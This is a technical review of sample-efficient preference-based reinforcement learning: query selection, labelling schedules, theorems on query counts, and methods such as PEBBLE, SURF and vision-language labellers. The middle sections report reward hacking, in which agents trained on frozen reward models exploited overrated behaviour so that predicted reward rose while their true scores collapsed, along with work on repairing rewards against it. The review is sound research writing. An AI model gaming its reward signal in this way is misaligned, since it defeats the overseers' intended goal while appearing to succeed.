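| Planning under preference uncertainty | Usual budgets from earlier work, varying by task | Three other methods | The task's true reward | Average success of 76.1%, against 60.8% to 62.6% |

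#### Bayesian preference inference

Training several copies of a large reward model to see where they disagree takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) train one model and estimate how uncertain the weights in its last layer are. That layer has only about 512 weights in their language-model experiment. The estimate depends on how sharply the training loss rises when each weight moves away from its best value. If the loss barely changes, the labels have not determined that weight well.

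The program uses this estimate to choose two of a language model's answers to compare. It draws one plausible set of rewards at random and takes the highest-scoring answer. It then looks for a second answer that is either also strong or has a very uncertain chance of beating the first. A setting, also called *α*, determines how much weight each aim gets.

With 1,400 queries, the reward model was 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on random pairs under all five settings of *α*, averaged over three runs. The advantage grew to 8.6 points with 3,500 queries, but that figure comes from a single run and the best of the five settings. The accuracy of the model trained on random pairs fell from 56.1% to 54.9%, even though it had two and a half times as many labels. Chance may therefore explain part of the larger advantage. The best setting also changed from 0.5 to 1,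 so a user would not have known in advance which to choose.

Cercola and colleagues measured how well the reward model predicted preferences, but they didn't measure the quality of the resulting language model. A gain of a few points in accuracy doesn't show how many fewer human answers would be needed to train a language model to a given standard.

#### Tournament-style pairing

In a Swiss chess tournament, players meet opponents with similar scores, so that fewer games are wasted on one-sided matches. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, applied this idea to comparisons. Their method starts with random pairs, updates the scores after each round, and then pairs the items again. It chooses pairs with a high value of

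*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the estimated probability that the first item wins. This product is highest at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when *p* is 0.9. They call the method Swiss InfoGain and use the formula to approximate information gain, but it depends only on how close the contest is. Like the entropy rule, it can't distinguish a pair that the program knows to be equal from one it knows nothing about.

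In a test on 100 simulated items with hidden scores, where the outcomes included ties and surprises, the method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs fitted with the Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better. The method therefore used about 86% fewer comparisons, the largest reduction of any test here.

The task was much narrower than training a policy, however. There are only 4,950 pairs of 100 items, so 17,500 random comparisons would cover each pair three or four times on average. The program only had to rank those 100 items, whereas a reward model for a robot has to score millions of moments that nobody has compared, and the robot's behaviour keeps changing.

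A tournament also can't start a new round until the results of the last one are in. Someone collecting random pairs can prepare them all in advance and send them to many people at once. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos acknowledge this trade-off, which matters most when people would have to wait between rounds.

#### Planning under preference uncertainty

The rules described so far choose among clips that the agent has already produced. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, also let uncertainty influence what the agent does. The agent learns several models of the reward, of how the world responds to actions, and of the long-term value of each situation. Before acting, it imagines possible sequences of actions and gives each a score:

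score = predicted reward + bonus for uncertainty.

It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. This leads it towards behaviour that looks promising but for which the models' predictions are uncertain. When the program selects pairs for comparison, it also favours clips with high predicted reward and high uncertainty, so it asks fewer questions that compare one way of failing with another. Once the budget runs out, the agent stops planning and follows a learned policy.

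On ten robot-arm tasks, this method's success rate averaged 76.1% over the whole of training. A version without the uncertainty bonuses or the new selection rule reached 62.6%. Two earlier methods that don't plan ahead reached 60.8% and 61.6%.

About half of the gain depended on the choice of questions. When Nabail and colleagues kept the planning bonuses but removed their selection rule, the average success rate fell from 76.1% to 69.3%. The full method did better on all ten tasks, but the difference varied widely. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, success fell from 36.4% to 11.2% without the rule. On the other nine tasks, the average difference was 4.6 points.

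They also tried replacing their rule with disagreement and with entropy on several of the harder tasks, and both did worse. With entropy, the agent succeeded at opening a door only 0.1% of the time. A simple measure of uncertainty can thus do more harm than good if it directs the questions to behaviour that doesn't help the agent with its task.

These results show that an agent can learn faster with the same number of answers. The method also remained effective on two tasks with fewer answers, but the experiments didn't establish how far the number could fall before performance suffers. The overseer always answered correctly from the true reward, so the experiments also didn't test whether people could judge the selected pairs.

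#### Choosing a whole batch

People usually answer questions in batches, and the ten pairs with the greatest disagreement may be nearly identical, so that the first answer makes the other nine redundant. To prevent this, *B-Pref* includes a hybrid rule that first keeps the most uncertain pairs and then chooses a varied set from them. On the four-legged robot, the simpler uncertainty rules still did better than the hybrid rule.

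Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose all the pairs in a batch together using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for getting the most information from a fixed number of measurements. They judge each pair by what it adds to the rest of the batch. Several people can answer at the same time, which removes some of the waiting that tournaments require. In their experiments, agents trained with few queries performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

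### Theorems on the number of queries

Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved an upper limit on how many answers a method needs for any task that meets certain assumptions, not only for tasks tested in experiments. In this method, the agent first explores without any reward to learn how the world responds to its actions. The program then chooses pairs of trajectories for people to compare.

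They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people's mistakes follow a known formula, such as the Bradley-Terry model. To find a policy whose expected reward is within *ε* of the best possible, the number of human answers then grows at most in proportion to

1/*ε*²,

leaving out logarithms. It also grows with the number of features, the length of an episode, and the limits placed on the size of the features and weights.

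Halving the remaining gap therefore takes four times as many answers. If 700 answers left an agent 10% short of the best policy, it would need 2,800 to get within 5% and 70,000 to get within 1%. These figures only illustrate the rate, because the theorem doesn't determine the starting point. The part of the *OPRIDE* limit that depends on the number of queries shrinks at the same rate.

Zhan and colleagues show that a more complicated environment does not increase the number of answers needed, provided that the reward stays equally simple. A robot in a cluttered room may need far more practice than one in an empty room, but it does not need to ask more questions to learn the same kind of goal. This supports exploring before asking any questions, at least where exploration is safe and takes few resources.

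The program can also decide during training whether to ask at all. The algorithm in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) asks for a comparison only if the predicted preference is sufficiently uncertain. Wu and Sun prove guarantees for both the quality of the agent's behaviour and the number of questions, assuming that rewards and the effects of actions are linear in known features. Their rule comes closest to the original problem of asking for an answer only when it is worth the effort of getting it.

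Neural networks are useful because real tasks rarely fit such simple formulas. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) replaces the linear assumption with the weaker assumption that rewards and the effects of actions vary smoothly from one situation to the next. In each round, the agent tries two policies from the same starting point, and a person says which did better. The person's mistakes again follow the Bradley-Terry model.

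After *K* comparisons, the total reward lost by not following the best policy grows at most in proportion to

*K*^(1 − *g*), where *g* = (*β* − 1)² / (2*β*(*β* + 1)),

again leaving out logarithms. The number *β* equals 2*ν*/*d* + 1, where *ν* measures how smooth the functions are and *d* is how many numbers describe a situation and an action. Since *g* is positive, the average loss per comparison shrinks towards zero, so the agent eventually learns to behave almost as well as possible from one bit per round.

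How quickly this happens depends heavily on *d*. For extremely smooth functions, *g* approaches ½, and halving the average loss takes four times as many comparisons, as in the simpler theorem. With *ν* = 2.5, the limit implies that halving the loss takes about ten times as many comparisons when *d* is 1, 4,096 times as many when *d* is 5, and about 10²⁷ times as many when *d* is 20, which is modest for a simulated robot.

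Real robots and games need far fewer answers than that. An upper limit has to cover the hardest reward that satisfies the assumptions, but a person's goal may depend on only a few of those twenty numbers, such as a robot's speed and height. The calculation shows that smoothness alone doesn't fully explain why 700 comparisons could teach a robot to run.

The limit also worsens when one episode can be much better than another, because near-certain choices give little information about how strong a preference is. Pavlovic and colleagues include a factor that grows roughly exponentially with the largest possible difference in total reward, reaching about 22,000 for a difference of 10.

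## When the human has to keep answering

Experiments on Atari games and simulated robots show that collecting all the labels before training often fails, because the first answers cover only what the agent could do at the time. Collecting them in one sitting would otherwise be easiest, since a person could answer 5,500 queries in a working day and then leave the agent to practise alone.

### Why early labels stop being enough

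As the policy improves, the agent reaches situations unlike any in the labelled clips, where the reward model's scores are little better than guesses. Because training makes the agent repeat whatever scores highest, it steers the agent towards behaviour that the reward model scores too high.

Suppose a robot's reward model correctly scores running at 2. It also scores behaviours that nobody has labelled. These are all worth 0, but their scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent can find ten such behaviours, the highest score among them averages 1.5, and running usually still looks best. If it can find 1,000, the highest averages 3.2, and the agent will almost certainly switch from running to something worthless. As the agent becomes more capable, it finds more of these errors, so a reward model that was good enough early in training may fail later.

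New labels correct the problem as it arises. Once the agent spends much of its time on an overrated behaviour, that behaviour appears in the clips people judge. They reject it, and its predicted reward falls.

### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without this correction by collecting all the labels before the policy began to learn. In the Atari games, a simulated overseer gave 5,000 labels this way and 5,500 in the ordinary runs.

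The resulting agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they repeated the same moves in extremely long rallies. Their reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong agent loses far more points than it wins, so the early clips probably contained many examples of losing a point and few of winning one. When the labels were spread over training, Pong agents won nearly every point. The overseer made no mistakes in either case, so human error can't explain the difference.

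### A finished reward model and a new agent

Ibarz and colleagues tested the reward model under more favorable conditions. For each of their nine Atari games, they took the reward model from the most successful run, after it had learned from 6,800 labels collected throughout training. They froze it, giving it no more labels, and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside a changing reward model, even though it had a fully trained reward model from its first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its true score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward model overrated and there was no new human feedback to correct the error. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the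 feedback was frozen. Agents with online feedback also had periods when predicted reward rose and scores fell, especially when the labels contained errors, but they recovered.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) looked for the cause using the cheetah robot and simulated labels. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the agent's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps, which changed how long it practised between rounds of labelling. With more practice, the original agents did better, but new agents trained on the frozen reward models did worse. In a run with 8 million steps, most of the labelled clips showed good running, and few showed the stages between bad and good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model therefore gave poor guidance to a new agent, which starts out clumsy.

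Labels that are enough to train one agent may therefore not be enough to train its replacement. Someone who needs only one working policy can keep it and discard the reward model, but training a different agent later with a better algorithm may require more labels.

Averaging several reward models can reduce this risk without any human time. McKinney and colleagues also tested a small two-room world, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely left that room, so the labels gave little information about the outer one, and a single network sometimes assigned it very high rewards. With a single network, new agents did substantially worse than the originals almost as often as they did better. With an average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

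In the running robot example, averaging five independent errors would reduce their standard deviation from 1 to 0.45, so the highest of 1,000 scores would average 1.4, below running's score of 2. The real benefit is smaller because the networks share some of their errors. McKinney and colleagues also warn that a remedy that works on small problems may not work on larger ones.

### Spreading the labels over training

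The 2017 and 2018 experiments collected a large first batch and then asked questions at a falling rate. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels (175 of 700) came from an untrained policy. In Atari the first batch contained 500. After that, the number of labels per step fell roughly in proportion to

5,000,000 / (*T* + 5,000,000),

where *T* is the number of steps the agent has taken. This fraction is ½ after 5 million steps and ⅒ after 45 million. On the robot tasks, 2 million replaced 5 million, so the rate halved sooner. Christiano and colleagues chose a falling rate as a compromise, because the agent needs a good reward model from the start but also needs new labels as it reaches new situations.

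For the 6,800-label schedule that Ibarz and colleagues used, the formula gives about 525 labels per million steps at the start of training and 48 at the end. About 1,600 of the labels fall in the second half. At 750 labels an hour, those take 2.1 of the nine hours of labelling, and the person must save that time for later because the agent has not yet produced the behaviour to be labelled.

The person also has to be available for much longer than nine hours. In the experiments with human labels, contractors labelled new clips about every six hours, after the agent had taken another 1.2 million steps. At that pace, training for 50 million steps takes more than ten days and about 42 labelling sessions. The first session after the initial batch would take 45 minutes and the last less than five.

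The experiments also differed in how long they kept old labels. A 5,500-label Atari run in 2017 kept only the latest 3,000, so by the end it had dropped the oldest 2,500, including all those from random play. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label. The cheetah results suggest that discarding old labels could make the reward model less useful for training a new agent.

#### Even, falling and rising rates

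In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared three schedules with the same total number of queries. The even schedule had the same number in every session, the falling schedule doubled the size of the first session, and the rising schedule halved it. Neither the falling nor the rising schedule gave a large improvement in most tasks, and they judged both less effective than the even schedule.

This comparison suggests that the exact rate of labeling matters little on walking and robot-arm tasks, where the agent received direct readings of its situation and the true reward was frequent. Nobody has shown the same for Atari, where an agent may discover an important part of the game only after millions of steps. The comparison also doesn't show that late labels are unnecessary, since all three schedules included new questions as the policy changed.

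Researchers still request feedback often at first and less often later, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* does with ratings. Its method also adjusts the rating scale during training. Early on, when nearly every attempt is bad, the scale has more levels for telling poor attempts apart.

#### When people's standards change

Answers collected over a long period may conflict because people come to expect more of the agent. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) studied recordings of 50 people who rated agents continuously while watching them learn. Each person spent five minutes on a bowling game and ten on each of two search games. In the search games, people often gave very different ratings to similar behaviour. Ji and Chen suggest that people first reward an agent for exploring and later mark it down for not heading straight to the goal.

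They therefore compared ratings only within five-second windows, which are too short for a person's standards to change much. Each window held ten ratings, or 45 pairs. The reward model trained on these pairs then guided the agent after the person had left. When the feedback was of good quality, this worked better than predicting the raw ratings.

Ten minutes of feedback can therefore support further practice, although while people were watching, these agents also had the advantage of a reward from the game at the end of an episode, which the Atari agents lacked. A version that combined many people's judgements did even better, and on the harder tasks it beat a reward designed by experts, but it used ten minutes of feedback from each of 50 people, or more than eight hours in total.

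### Asking about what the agent does now

Questions asked late in training help the agent most when they are about its current behaviour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes taking both clips in every query from the agent's recent practice. It compares this rule on locomotion tasks with versions that draw 20% or 50% of queries from a wider range of behaviour, and concludes that recent clips are better when feedback is limited.

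That advice suits someone who will keep the policy and discard the reward model, but not someone who wants to reuse the reward model, because a new agent also has to learn from its early failures. A small feedback budget may not be enough to meet both needs.

Reward models for chatbots also go out of date. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), models trained on earlier batches of human choices correctly predicted only 55–60% of later choices in static chats and 50–55% in interactive ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

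### When one batch is enough

One batch of labels can be enough in offline learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The agent does not act during training, so it cannot produce new situations for anyone to judge. Recent results show that offline learning can work well with few labels.

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on unlabeled recordings so that it could produce policies for many possible goals. They then used 2,000 comparisons to identify the intended goal and adjust the network to it. Their method scored above 900 out of 1,000 on seven of 16 simulated tasks. On the two-legged walker it averaged 763, while the best of five earlier offline methods averaged 254.

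Cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the method's performance on four-legged robot tasks by only about 10%. At 3.6 seconds per answer, that would cut human time from two hours to 12 minutes, though a simulated overseer answered the queries for all 16 tasks. In a smaller test with existing human labels, the method got a robot arm to press a button 71% of the time.

The weak point is the choice of recordings. In one group of tasks, the agent had to move a point to a corner of a square. It scored between 598 and 927 for three of the corners, but 6 for the bottom right. Yang and colleagues mainly blame the recordings, which included little movement in that part of the square. The agent could not fill this gap during training, whereas an online agent could have gone there and asked about it.

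Overrated behaviour is also a danger offline. When Yang and colleagues put a separately trained reward model into the same system, the average on the four-legged tasks fell from 847 to 714. *OPRIDE* deals with this by applying the learned reward pessimistically, so uncertain high scores count for less. It also chooses queries for what they reveal about the best policy.

### Deciding when to stop

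An online agent needs a test for whether its reward model requires further correction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a human-written reward function and corrects it in rounds. In each round, a human overseer compares the current policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, for example one that imitates a few human drivers. The program then mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the written function ranked higher but the overseer rejected. After two rounds, this method performed much better than the alternatives on three of four tasks.

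They also proved a result that suggests a stopping rule. If another round of answers leaves the best policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers about every pair of episodes the two policies could produce, which is far more than a person could give. It also guarantees only that the policy is as good as the reference policy, which may be poor.

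New policies trained on the repaired rewards reliably performed well. Training for longer than in the repair rounds did no harm in tasks of controlling traffic and setting pandemic restrictions, but it eventually made the policy worse in a task of giving insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. Extending the training on the insulin task would require further checks by a person. These could be slow, because the simulated overseer compared whole episodes of up to 5,760 steps instead of clips lasting a second or two.

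## Methods that learn more from fewer answers

A comparison supplies at most about one bit of information, so an agent that learns a difficult task from a few hundred comparisons must get most of its information elsewhere. Researchers have used the agent's practice before it asks its first question, unlabelled clips, data from earlier tasks, and networks trained on pictures and text. All of these reduce the number of human answers needed, but they require computing, recorded behaviour or earlier labels.

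### PEBBLE: explore first, then reuse every step

An untrained robot mostly twitches on the floor, and two clips of twitching give a person little to choose between. In the PEBBLE method, Lee and colleagues therefore have the agent practise before anyone answers a question. For 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes, it earns a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already visited:

*r*(*s*) = log ‖*s* − *s*ₖ‖.

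Here *s* is the current situation, described by numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and *s*ₖ is its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the agent's memory. When the robot lies flat, as it often has before, that neighbour might be at a distance of 0.1. In a posture the robot has hardly ever reached, the distance might be 1, which makes the reward 2.3 higher. The formula comes from a standard estimate of entropy, which here measures the variety of situations the agent visits. This phase takes no human time, and the first clips a person sees afterwards show more varied behaviour.

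PEBBLE also learns more from the agent's experience. The policy gradient methods that Christiano and colleagues used learn from recent experience and then discard it. Lee and colleagues used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores its experience and learns from the same steps many times. But stored rewards go out of date. Suppose an early reward model gave a fall a reward of 0.3, and later answers lowered that to −0.5. An agent learning from the old record would still learn that falling is rewarded. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues had done something similar in Atari, recomputing the rewards each time the agent learned from a stored batch.

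Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on a simulated cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, with budgets of 400, 700 and 1,400 queries. A simulated overseer answered the queries; a person taking 3.6 seconds per answer would need between 24 and 84 minutes. With 1,400 queries, the agents did as well as agents trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. The researchers' own version of the 2017 method, given 1,400 or 2,100 queries, never did as well as its counterpart trained on the true reward.

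That comparison doesn't show exactly how many queries PEBBLE saves, because the older method might have needed 3,000 or 10,000. The two systems also differed in their learning algorithm and in how they chose questions. Tests that removed one part of PEBBLE at a time are more informative. On the four-legged robot with 1,400 queries, recomputing the stored rewards greatly improved performance, and exploring first improved it further. Exploration also helped the older method on the walker and the four-legged robot, so its benefit doesn't depend on the rest of PEBBLE.

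PEBBLE needs many more queries for robot arms. It matched training on the true reward on six Meta-World tasks, but this took between 2,500 and 50,000 queries per task. In the experiments in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, early exploration brought no large improvement on these tasks, which suggests one reason. A four-legged robot can try out much of its range of movement quickly, but a robot arm has to reach and handle a particular object. The arm can move through thousands of new positions without touching that object.

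#### What people taught with PEBBLE

Lee and colleagues also answered queries themselves, comparing one-second clips and spending at most an hour on each behaviour. With 50 answers they taught a cart to swing a pole around, and with another 50 they taught the one-legged hopper a backflip. Teaching the four-legged robot to wave a front leg took 200 answers. To check that they controlled the result, they taught variations, such as waving a different leg or spinning the other way.

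Another 200 answers corrected a fault in a standard reward function. The two-legged walker could earn the maximum score by walking on one leg, and agents trained on that score did so. The walker trained on human answers used both legs. A simulated overseer working from the standard reward could not have made this correction, because that reward gives no higher score for using both legs.

### Automatic labels for unlabelled clips

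The agent's memory contains a practically unlimited supply of pairs of clips that nobody has judged. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model's own predictions to label some of them. In each feedback session, the program draws ten times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones. If the reward model's predicted probability that one clip wins is above a threshold, usually 0.99, the program records that clip as the winner. Otherwise, it ignores the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of at least 0.99 means that the clips' summed rewards differ by at least about 4.6.

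The reward model then trains on both kinds of label, with the two average losses weighted equally. The automatic labels push the model towards rewards that clearly separate good clips from bad ones, which helps if similar behaviour deserves similar reward. But they add no new information about what the person wants, and they do harm when the model is confidently wrong, because training then strengthens the mistake. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 made the results worse.

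SURF also makes several training examples from each answer. It cuts a shorter stretch from each of the two clips, starting at random points, and keeps the original label. The stretches must be the same length because the model compares sums of rewards. If one robot runs faster than another over a whole second, it probably runs faster for most of that second too. Cropping is riskier when a single event decided the choice, as in a shooting game, because the cut may remove the event and leave a label that no longer fits.

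On a Meta-World task of opening a window, SURF matched training on the true reward with 400 simulated queries, while PEBBLE did far worse with the same number. Park and colleagues say PEBBLE needs 2,500 queries, about six times as many, but the PEBBLE paper's robot-arm tests used no fewer than 2,500, so the true ratio may be lower. With equal budgets, SURF beat PEBBLE on all six robot-arm tasks compared and matched training on the true reward in four of them.

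On the two-legged walker, Park and colleagues tried budgets from 50 to 400 queries. SURF improved on PEBBLE at every budget, most of all at 50 and 100. Automatic labels and cropping each helped on their own, and using both worked best. No person answered any of the queries, but Park and colleagues describe budgets of 100 or 1,000 as taking a few human minutes. At 3.6 seconds per answer, 100 queries would take six minutes, but 1,000 would take an hour.

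#### Why this had failed on Atari

Four years earlier, Ibarz and colleagues had tried a different technique, then the state of the art, for using unlabelled observations in Atari. It made training less stable and hardly reduced the number of labels needed. They also gave the reward model the first layers of a network trained to recognise photographs, which helped slightly on a few games. Sharing layers between the policy and the reward model, or copying them from one to the other, destabilised training.

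Ibarz and colleagues could not tell whether the Atari images or the nature of the rewards had caused the problem. The rewards now seem the more likely cause, because SURF also worked when the agent saw only images, and on the walker it matched training on the true reward with 200 queries. A walker's reward changes gradually as it speeds up, whereas two nearly identical frames of Pong can differ by a whole point, so a method that assumes similar situations should get similar rewards suits the walker much better. Nobody has run SURF on the same Atari games, so the difference between the two techniques may also matter.

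### Reward models pretrained on earlier tasks

Someone who has taught a robot to open a window and a drawer should not have to start from scratch to teach it to open a door. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* applies this idea to the reward model, using a general technique called model-agnostic meta-learning to search for starting weights *ψ* from which the model can adapt to a new task with very few labels.

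For each earlier task *i*, with its set of labels *D*ᵢ, the program makes a copy of the reward model. It adjusts the copy by one small step on some of those labels and then measures the copy's loss. It changes *ψ* to reduce the total loss of the adjusted copies:

Σᵢ *L*(*ψ* − *α*∇*L*(*ψ*, *D*ᵢ), *D*ᵢ),

where *α* sets the size of the step. A model with these weights may predict preferences poorly on every task until it adapts. When a person starts teaching a new task, the program adapts the model to the first few answers. After each later batch it goes back to *ψ* and adapts again to all the answers so far. This worked better than continuing from the previously adapted weights.

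The researchers pretrained on ten Meta-World tasks and tested on six others. They limited queries to a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest query budgets, or 200 for closing a window or a door, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. The agents solved almost all the tasks nearly every time, and did worse than agents trained on the true reward only at pressing a button. Halving the number of queries again made almost no difference on three tasks. PEBBLE could not learn a useful policy with the reduced budgets.

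#### Results with real answers

These budgets were small enough to try with people. One person, who knew both the method and the tasks, gave 36 answers to guide a point to a hidden goal, 48 for a two-jointed arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. The sessions lasted from 22 minutes to about an hour, including time spent waiting for the computer. The person was training four policies side by side, two of them with PEBBLE, so if all four had the same budget, each answer took about nine seconds.

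The pretrained reward model led to better policies than PEBBLE on the point, arm and window tasks, and PEBBLE never learned to close the window. The pretrained model also made the questions about the window and door easier to answer. Agents trained with it moved toward the object early on, so the person could compare a closed window with an open one instead of two nearly identical arm positions.

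Pretraining may have held the agent back on the door task. PEBBLE made some progress by slamming the arm into the door, while the pretrained model favoured grasping the handle first, as in earlier tasks. The researchers expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better on a task very unlike the earlier ones.

Three more people taught the two-jointed arm with 48 answers per policy, and pretraining helped all three. Performance began to fall once fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward, meaning that more than 12 of the 48 disagreed with it.

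In another test, the researchers trained policies in simulation and moved them to a real robot arm. After 2,000 queries, the arm pushed a block to an average of 19 cm from one target and 6 cm from another, compared with 28 cm and 17 cm for PEBBLE. Neither average met the researchers' threshold for success, which was 5 cm.

#### The cost of the earlier tasks

The small budgets exclude the labels used for pretraining. Pretraining used ten Meta-World tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 labelled pairs per variation, or 1.5 million labels in total. A person would need 1,500 hours to provide them at 3.6 seconds each. After pretraining, learning to sweep an object into a hole took 47,500 fewer queries than PEBBLE's largest budget, so pretraining on hand-labelled data would reduce the total number of labels only after about 32 new tasks of that difficulty.

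In these experiments, a program computed the labels from known rewards, without human effort. The method therefore makes most sense for someone who already has a family of simulated tasks with reward functions and wants to add tasks that lack them. Where earlier tasks have trained policies but no recorded rewards, the researchers suggest comparing the policies' behaviour directly. For example, when the task is to open a door, a clip from a door-opening policy should be preferred to one from a drawer-opening policy.

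### Learning from recordings without rewards

The offline method of Yang and colleagues uses no labels from earlier tasks. Before anyone states a goal, a network learns from recordings which situations tend to follow each action. This makes it possible to evaluate any goal later. If *M*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) measures how much time the agent will spend in situation *s*′ after taking action *a* in situation *s*, with early visits counting more than late ones, the expected total reward is

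*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *r*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all situations *s*′.

Storing *M* for every combination is impossible, so the network approximates it as a product of two lists of numbers. One list describes the present situation and action, and the other, *B*(*s*′), describes the later situation. A goal then becomes a list, **z**, of only 50 or 100 numbers, which the policy takes as an input. The program uses the human comparisons to find **z**, a much smaller job than training a whole reward model. It averages *B* over each clip to get **b**₁ and **b**₂. It then predicts the person's choice with the Bradley-Terry formula, replacing each clip's summed reward with a measure of how closely **b**₁ or **b**₂ points in the same direction as **z**. Training moves **z** towards the preferred clips and away from the others.

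With 2,000 simulated comparisons, finding **z** alone gave an average score of 533 on the four walker tasks and 663 on the four tasks with the four-legged robot. Also using the comparisons to adjust the network raised these averages by 230 and 184 points, respectively. Most of the preparation for a new goal can therefore happen in advance, but the general-purpose network still needs some adjustment.

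The recordings came from agents that explored without any goal for 5 million steps per type of robot. For the walker, pretraining took 18.5 hours of computing, and adapting the network to its four tasks took another 50. One of the earlier offline methods needed 44 hours in total. On a real robot, collecting the recordings could well require more resources than the computing.

Results with human labels are less impressive. The 71% success rate at pressing a button came from 200 existing comparisons, but an earlier method reached 70%. Yang and colleagues also used 100 human comparisons of a robot hand turning a pen. Their method scored 70 on recordings of human demonstrations, while the best earlier method scored 76. On recordings from a policy that imitated people, theirs scored 89 and the best earlier method scored 75. Between 55% and 60% of those human labels contradicted the true reward,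 more than the 50% expected from random labels. Either the annotators were judging something other than what the true reward measures, or the agents got most of their skill from the recordings.

### Vision-language models as part of the overseer

A vision-language model is a network trained on images and text together. It can identify which of two pictures better matches a description such as "open the drawer", so it can make the comparisons a person would otherwise make. The person then only has to write the description and check the resulting behaviour.

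*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a method that shows a vision-language model the first, middle and last frame of each clip and asks it to describe and compare the clips. A second request turns that reply into a choice between the clips. The method uses three frames because a single frame, though faster, showed too little of the movement.

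The labels can contain many errors, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses them more cautiously. Potential-based shaping adds a bonus to an existing reward when the agent moves to a more promising situation and subtracts it when the agent moves back. Bonuses of this form don't change which policy is best, though bad labels can still slow learning. Somebody still has to supply the basic reward. In a simulated kitchen, where the scenes are harder to interpret, the researchers had to add a longer task description to get more accurate labels.

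When a machine gives the feedback, ranking several results at once may work better than comparing pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) has the vision-language model produce such rankings. The reward model then learns from them using the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the options, then the best of the rest, and so on. Four options have 24 possible orders, so one ranking can contain up to 4.6 bits of information. Researchers rarely ask people for rankings, partly because people find long rankings harder than pairs.

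#### Sending only the uncertain pairs to the overseer

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes ROVED, a system that divides the work of comparing clips between a machine and an overseer. ROVED uses a small, fast type of vision-language model that turns a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers. It scores how well the picture fits the sentence by how closely the lists match. It then adds up these scores over each clip and provisionally labels the clip with the higher total as the better one.

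The program then checks that label against the reward model's prediction. If the two roughly agree, it keeps the label. If the reward model gives the label a probability below one in a thousand, the program reverses it. The program sends some of the uncertain pairs in between to the overseer. After an initial 250 answers, it forms 128 new pairs every 3,000 steps and asks the overseer about at most 32 of them. The answers train the reward model and correct the vision-language model. The vision-language model also learns from the agent's own experience to recognise which action leads from one image to the next.

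On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with about half as many queries to the overseer in most cases. It needed 64% fewer queries for pressing a button, 67% fewer for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. Ghosh and colleagues based these comparisons on the smallest number of queries that brought PEBBLE's success rate above 50%, a lower standard than the near-perfect success in some other studies.

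Each part of the system contributed. Vision-language models alone achieved no meaningful success on these tasks. When the program sent random pairs to the overseer instead of uncertain ones, performance fell, though it could still exceed PEBBLE's with the same amount of feedback. Without corrections to the vision-language model, the agents improved at first and then got worse.

A corrected model also helped with the next task. After learning to open a door or close a window, the system needed 75–90% fewer queries than PEBBLE for a related task. In the best case, it needed 2,500 queries instead of 25,000, not counting those for the first task.

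Ghosh and colleagues also replaced the overseer with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older large model from Google. ROVED cut the number of requests to it from 20,000 to 10,000 with no loss in performance. The large model took about five seconds per query, longer than the contractors took in 2017, while the small one took less than a hundredth of a second. Ghosh and colleagues report no test with people. Even 2,500 answers would take a person two and a half hours, and the pairs that are hard for both models may also be the hardest for a person to judge.

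### Comparing the budgets

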